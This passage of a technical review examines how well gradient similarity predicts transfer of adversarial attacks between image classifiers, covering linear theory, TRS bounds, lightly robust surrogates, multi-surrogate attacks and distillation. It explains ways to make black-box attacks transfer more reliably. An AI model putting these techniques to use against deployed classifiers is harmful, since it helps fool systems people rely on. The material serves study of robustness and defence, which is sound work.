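The cross-entropy loss for the true label has the same slope in both models, because it weights the slope of each wrong logit by that class's probability and the totals happen to be equal. The margin loss uses only the strongest wrong class, A, whose logit rises in one model and falls in the other. An attacker who targets A also needs opposite steps on the two models.

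With two classes, the cross-entropy and margin gradients point in the same direction, so a cosine bound on one applies to the other. A distance bound does not transfer as easily, because cross-entropy shrinks the gradient when the model is confident.

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), targeted attacks have their own margin loss: the attacker minimises the highest logit outside the target class minus the target's logit. Reversing the sign of the untargeted margin loss does not give this quantity when there are more than two classes. *TRS* partly avoids this problem by requiring its cosine bound to hold for every label, including any target, but the bound still applies to one chosen training loss.

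Even if two models have the same margin gradient, an attack that follows it may fail on both. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) points out that the margin gradient is the sum of two terms, one for each logit, and that the larger term can outweigh the other and move the input in a poor direction. In its one-dimensional example, the attack moves towards a point that the model still classifies correctly. Two models with this flaw would both seem robust when tested with the same attack, although neither might be.

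### A bound on the wrong gradients or inputs

Similar gradients with respect to the weights do not imply similar input gradients. For a logistic regression with score w·x, the weight gradient on one example is a multiple of x, and the input gradient is a multiple of w. If two such models have opposite weights, their weight gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 on every example, because both point in the direction of x or both point in the opposite direction. Their input gradients have a cosine similarity of −1. Two models that learn similarly from the same data may therefore respond differently to an attack.

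Published similarity scores are usually averages over test inputs, not bounds. *RobustBlack* (2024) averages the cosine between two models' cross-entropy gradients over 1,000 ImageNet images, and Demontis and colleagues average theirs over the attacks' starting inputs. An average of 0.5 could come from a cosine of 0.5 on every image, or from a cosine of 1 on three-quarters of the images and −1 on the rest.

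*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a similar average but criticizes the cosine for treating every pixel as an active contributor, even though robust models largely ignore many of them. The paper favors recording whether an attacker can use a pixel instead of the exact size of its gradient.

The choice of sampled inputs also matters. If we remove the first hidden unit from the small network, the gradient at the clean input (1, 2) stays the same because that unit is off there. A comparison at that input would therefore give a distance of 0 and a cosine of 1. The two networks' gradients also match in about 83% of the square that a budget of 1.2 allows. But at the corner (2.2, 0.8), the original network's score is 0.9 and the reduced network's is −1.9, so only the original makes a mistake.

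In the reinforcement-trained network of Zou and colleagues, successive gradients along a PGD attack pointed partly against each other. If a model's gradient can turn that far in one step, two models whose gradients are similar at the original image may no longer have similar gradients after the first step.

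## How well does gradient similarity predict whether an attack transfers?

Researchers measure two models' gradients on a sample of inputs and check whether attacks made on one model fool the other. They usually start from the linear result of Demontis and colleagues, in which the cosine between the gradients equals the fraction of a white-box attack's gain that the surrogate attack achieves.

### What the cosine leaves out

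The cosine correctly predicts a surrogate step's share of the best possible gain on the target only under an ℓ2 budget. For example, if the target's gradient is (4, −3) and the surrogate's is (1, −2), their cosine is 0.89, so an ℓ2 step along the surrogate's gradient achieves 89% of the best gain. Under an ℓ∞ budget the share is 100%, because the two gradients have the same signs. Under an ℓ1 budget it is 75%, because the step changes only the surrogate's steepest coordinate, which is not the target's.

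An attack can achieve a large share of the possible increase in a target's loss and still raise it too little to change the answer. Suppose two targets have gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the surrogate's, and each gives a wrong answer once its loss rises by 1. With ε = 1, a target whose gradient has length 0.5 sees its loss rise by only 0.25, so its answer stays correct. If the gradient has length 4, the loss rises by 2 and the answer becomes wrong.

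For this reason, Demontis and colleagues also consider the length of the target's gradient, which limits how much any small attack can achieve. Their remaining factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given input changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, the peaks the attack finds may be specific to one training run, and the target is unlikely to share them.

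### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested these factors on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each of six kinds of model, including logistic regression, neural networks and random forests. They trained the surrogates on 5,900 images that were not in the targets' training data, and the attacker made no queries.

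Pairs of models whose gradients had a higher cosine similarity had more similar adversarial perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to matching the error rate of a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Within each kind of model that could be attacked with gradients, the less complex version had a shorter gradient and was harder to fool. This pattern did not hold across kinds of model, since the more complex logistic regression had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

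Simpler surrogates had less variable losses, and their attacks transferred better on average. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well, so an attacker may need only a small sample of similar images.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no useful input gradient, so their gradient similarity to a surrogate is undefined. Attacks from most of the other models still fooled them. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and an attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a low threshold like this in every tree.

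The malware test used Android apps described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, since removing one could break the app. The main findings were the same, except that random forests resisted these attacks much better, because changing a few features rarely affects every tree.

These experiments support using the cosine to compare surrogates for a given target. But the tasks had only two classes, and the largest neural networks had a few hundred hidden units.

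### Transfer between nearly orthogonal gradients

Results on larger models fit the linear account less well. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017) that attacks transferred between ImageNet models whose gradients were nearly at right angles.

Attacks may transfer despite low gradient similarity partly because the experiments allow large perturbations. Under the linear approximation, a transfer attack at a cosine of 0.1 needs about ten times as large a perturbation as a white-box attack. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a large image network with ε = 0.007, while transfer experiments on ImageNet often allow 16/255, about nine times as much. A cosine of 0.1 is also about 50 times the typical cosine for a random direction on Inception v3.

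Gradients can also be exactly at right angles while the models remain almost identical. *TRS* illustrates this with two decision boundaries that run very close together but cross at right angles almost everywhere. For a concrete case, let the inputs be a and b, and let T(a) be a zigzag that rises and falls between 0 and 0.01 with slopes of 1 and −1. Two models err when their scores are positive:

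first score = b − T(a), second score = b + T(a).

The two models' gradients are (−T′, 1) and (T′, 1), where T′ is the slope of the zigzag. Their inner product is 1 − T′², which is zero everywhere except at the corners, where neither gradient exists. But the models' scores never differ by more than 0.02. If b starts at −1, raising it by 1.02 makes both models err. Following the first model's gradient also makes both err, because every step raises b.

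This is possible only because the gradients change direction so sharply. When the two models' gradients start at right angles, a step of length ε along the first model's gradient can raise the second model's loss by at most the curvature term, βε²/2, which is tiny for a smooth model.

### Bounds on the probability of transfer

*TRS* proves bounds that combine gradient similarity with smoothness. The theorems for targeted attacks define transfer as both models classifying the clean input correctly and then both giving the attacker's chosen wrong answer. With S for the lowest cosine between the models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels, the lower bound has the form

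probability of transfer ≥ C − k√(1 − S).

C and k depend on the budget, the models' clean error rates, the attack's success on the surrogate and the smoothness of both losses. A higher S raises the bound. When the models are less smooth (larger β), C is lower and k is higher, so the same similarity guarantees less.

The theorem is better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its size. If the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes clean errors, then

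C = (c₂ − c₁) / (c₂ + ε).

Both constants come from the ratio of the change in loss needed for the attack to the length of the gradient. c₁ is the ratio's largest value on the surrogate, with an allowance for curvature added, and c₂ is its smallest value on the target, with the allowance subtracted. If the two models are identical, every successful attack would transfer, but c₂ cannot exceed c₁, so C is zero or negative and the bound guarantees nothing.

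The upper bound uses the highest cosine, S̄:

probability of transfer ≤ R / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε²).

Here R is the sum of the two models' average clean losses, ℓ is the smallest loss either model gives the target label on a clean input, and B is the greatest length of either gradient. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

Suppose R = 0.1, ℓ = 3, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.2. The bound is 12.5% if the gradients can be parallel and 9.1% if they are always at right angles. Halving the maximum gradient length without changing the cosine lowers the bound from 12.5% to 5.6%, which is a larger reduction than keeping the gradients at right angles gives.

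### Training models to resist the same attack

*TRS* also turns the theory into a method for training ensembles, groups of models that make a joint prediction. The method penalises the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of gradients, because penalising the cosine itself would push the gradients to point in opposite directions. It also searches around each training image for the point where the gradients are longest and penalises their length there to encourage smoothness.

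The table shows the ensembles' accuracy under a 50-step white-box PGD attack. DVERGE was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, short gradients at training images | 73.4% | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
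| TRS | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Penalising only the cosine between the models' gradients did not stop PGD. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy against a single sign step with ε = 0.02, but 0% against PGD with ε = 0.01. We would expect this if the gradients were at right angles at the original image but changed direction quickly nearby.

Attacks made on one member of the TRS ensemble also transferred less to its other members. Against attacks made on ordinary ensembles with ε = 0.06, the TRS ensemble kept over 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every other method kept less than 6%.

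These results are from 2021, and a stronger attack could lower them. For most attacks, the white-box tests on CIFAR-10 also stopped at a perturbation size of 0.02, below the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). At 0.02, PGD had already reduced accuracy to 15.1%.

### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer best

Similarity alone does not decide whether an attack transfers. Adversarial training with a small budget makes a surrogate less like its target, yet strengthens the transferred attack. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured smoothness and gradient similarity as they increased the training budget. The surrogate quickly became smoother, while its gradients gradually became less similar to those of ordinary targets.

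Adversarially training the surrogate improved transfer at first. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the attack success rate against the classifier MobileNetV2 from 18.3% to 59.3% with an attack budget of 8/255. With larger training budgets, the surrogate gained little more smoothness but kept losing gradient similarity, and transfer became worse again.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found the same peak on ImageNet. They used ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their training budget and attacked two transformer-based classifiers with ε = 16/255:

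| Surrogate's training budget | Success against Swin-B | Success against ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 62.6% |

These rates include images that the targets misclassify without an attack, but those errors cannot explain the changes down each column, because the target and the images stay the same.

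The peak partly contradicts the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer strongly regularised surrogates, since a heavily trained surrogate is smoother but transfers less well than a lightly trained one. Gradient similarity still matters. Zhang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. This made the surrogates smoother but their gradients less similar to the targets'. Attack success against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.0% to 61.8% or 63.4%, depending on the strength of the smoothing.

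The best surrogates in their tests combined two training methods. One limits how strongly the model's outputs respond to the input, which promotes smoothness. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and it increased gradient similarity more. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the combination raised the attack success rate against VGG16 from 71.4% to 96.6%.

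Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces gradient similarity because it adds images unlike natural ones to the training data. Data augmentation, which alters the training images in other ways, also reduced similarity in their experiments. This result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because each training method changes a model in several ways.

### Measuring alignment along the attack path

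Most studies measure gradient similarity at the original image. Jiang and Chen compared this with similarity along the attack path in a study of input diversity. Input diversity, a common addition to transfer attacks, randomly shrinks and pads the image at each step.

Input diversity raised the average success of attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 58.6% across four ImageNet target models. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen asked whether changes in gradient alignment could explain which images were affected. They measured alignment as the cosine between the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients, because their attack takes sign steps.

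The outcome they tried to predict was whether turning on input diversity would change an attack on a particular image from success to failure or the reverse. They did not test whether alignment predicts transfer in general. For each of eight surrogate–target pairs, they calculated the correlation across images between this outcome and several measurements:

| Measurement | Pairs with a significant correlation | Median size of correlation |
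|---|---|---|
| Alignment at the original image | 0 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Average alignment along the attack path | 8 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Target's loss, added up along the path | 7 of 8 | 0.20 |
| Target's margin, added up along the path | 8 of 8 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between images, so "eight of eight" does not mean that alignment correctly predicted every attack. Alignment along the path predicted success better for whole pairs. When input diversity changed a pair's average alignment, the success rate always moved in the same direction.

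One likely reason gradient similarity at the original image predicts transfer so poorly is that an ordinary network's gradient changes quickly as the image changes. When Jiang and Chen added random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel, an ordinary ResNet-50's gradient had an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 with the original gradient. The average was 0.36 for Swin-B and 0.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Jiang and Chen's attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 times the noise limit.

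The path measurement is more useful for explaining an attack than for planning one. It requires running the attack and computing the target's gradient at every step, so an attacker who has only a surrogate cannot use it.

### Comparing activations instead

Two networks can also be similar in their activations, the values their layers produce for the same inputs. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared the activations of 20 image classifiers and tested 14 attacks. They hoped developers could estimate a new network's vulnerability from its similarity to existing ones.

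The study found no consistent correlation between similarity and transfer. The results hinted at one for AlexNet and for the VGG and DenseNet families, but not for ResNet or RegNet. The networks' overall similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which would make any relationship harder to detect.

Klause and Bunzel then trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates from the similarity scores and each network's number of layers. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate. For white-box attacks, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average rate.

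The tree's success on black-box attacks is weak evidence that similarity matters. Those transfer rates varied little, and the tree could use the number of layers to recognise individual networks, which appeared in both the training and test pairs. The rates are also odd, because several attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time after transfer, while attacks on the network they were made for succeeded only about 87% of the time. Similar activations do not imply similar input gradients, so the study does not directly test the cosine similarity of gradients.

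### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who does not know which surrogate best matches the target can attack several together by adding their losses. The gradient of the total is the sum of the separate gradients, so directions that the surrogates share reinforce each other, while those specific to one model tend to cancel.

Suppose every model's gradient has the same length and consists of a common part and a part of its own, with all the individual parts at right angles to the common part and to each other. If any two models have a cosine of ρ, the combined gradient of n surrogates has a cosine with a new target's gradient of

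ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Surrogates | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.26 |
| No limit | 0.32 |

Eight surrogates therefore more than double the linear gain, even though the gradients of any two models are nearly orthogonal. Each additional surrogate adds less, because the component the models share is only a limited part of the target's gradient.

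The benefit of attacking several surrogates depends on their differing from the target in different ways. If they all share a direction that the target lacks, adding more surrogates that share it does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that attacking several models taken from the neighbourhood of one good surrogate could make transfer worse.

Adding the losses can also let the surrogate with the larger gradient dominate. If two gradients at right angles have lengths of 10 and 1, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the longer and only 0.10 with the shorter. Scaling both to the same length first gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

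### Copying the target

An attacker who can query the target can also train the surrogate to copy the target's answers, a process called distillation. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses distillation in an attack that repeatedly trains a surrogate on the target's answers, attacks the surrogate, and tests the result on the target. The set of queried inputs grows while the search region shrinks, and the paper proves that the attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds.

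A simplified argument shows how repeated copying can lead to such a guarantee:

1. An attempt fools the surrogate but not the target. The attacker retrains the surrogate until it classifies that input correctly with a margin of at least m.
2. If the surrogate's margin can change by at most s per unit of distance, the surrogate now has no adversarial example within m/s of the failed attempt.
3. Every new attempt must therefore be at least m/s from all the earlier failures. Only a finite number of such points fit within the perturbation budget, so the failures must eventually stop.

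This argument assumes that the surrogate can fit every past answer without exceeding the limit s, and that the attacker finds an adversarial example for the surrogate whenever one exists. It also assumes that the surrogate always has an adversarial example until the target errs. Otherwise the search could end with a surrogate that resists every allowed change before the attacker has fooled the target.

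The argument also doesn't guarantee a practical number of queries. Under an ℓ2 budget, its upper bound on the number of failures is (1 + 2εs/m)^d. The surrogate can have an adversarial example only if εs is at least m, so this bound is never below 3^d, or about 10³⁷⁴ for an MNIST image. Shrinking the search region is one way to avoid covering the whole original region.

This argument requires the surrogate to match the target's outputs at the inputs the attacker has tried. It does not require gradient similarity, so the two models' gradients at those inputs can point in quite different directions.
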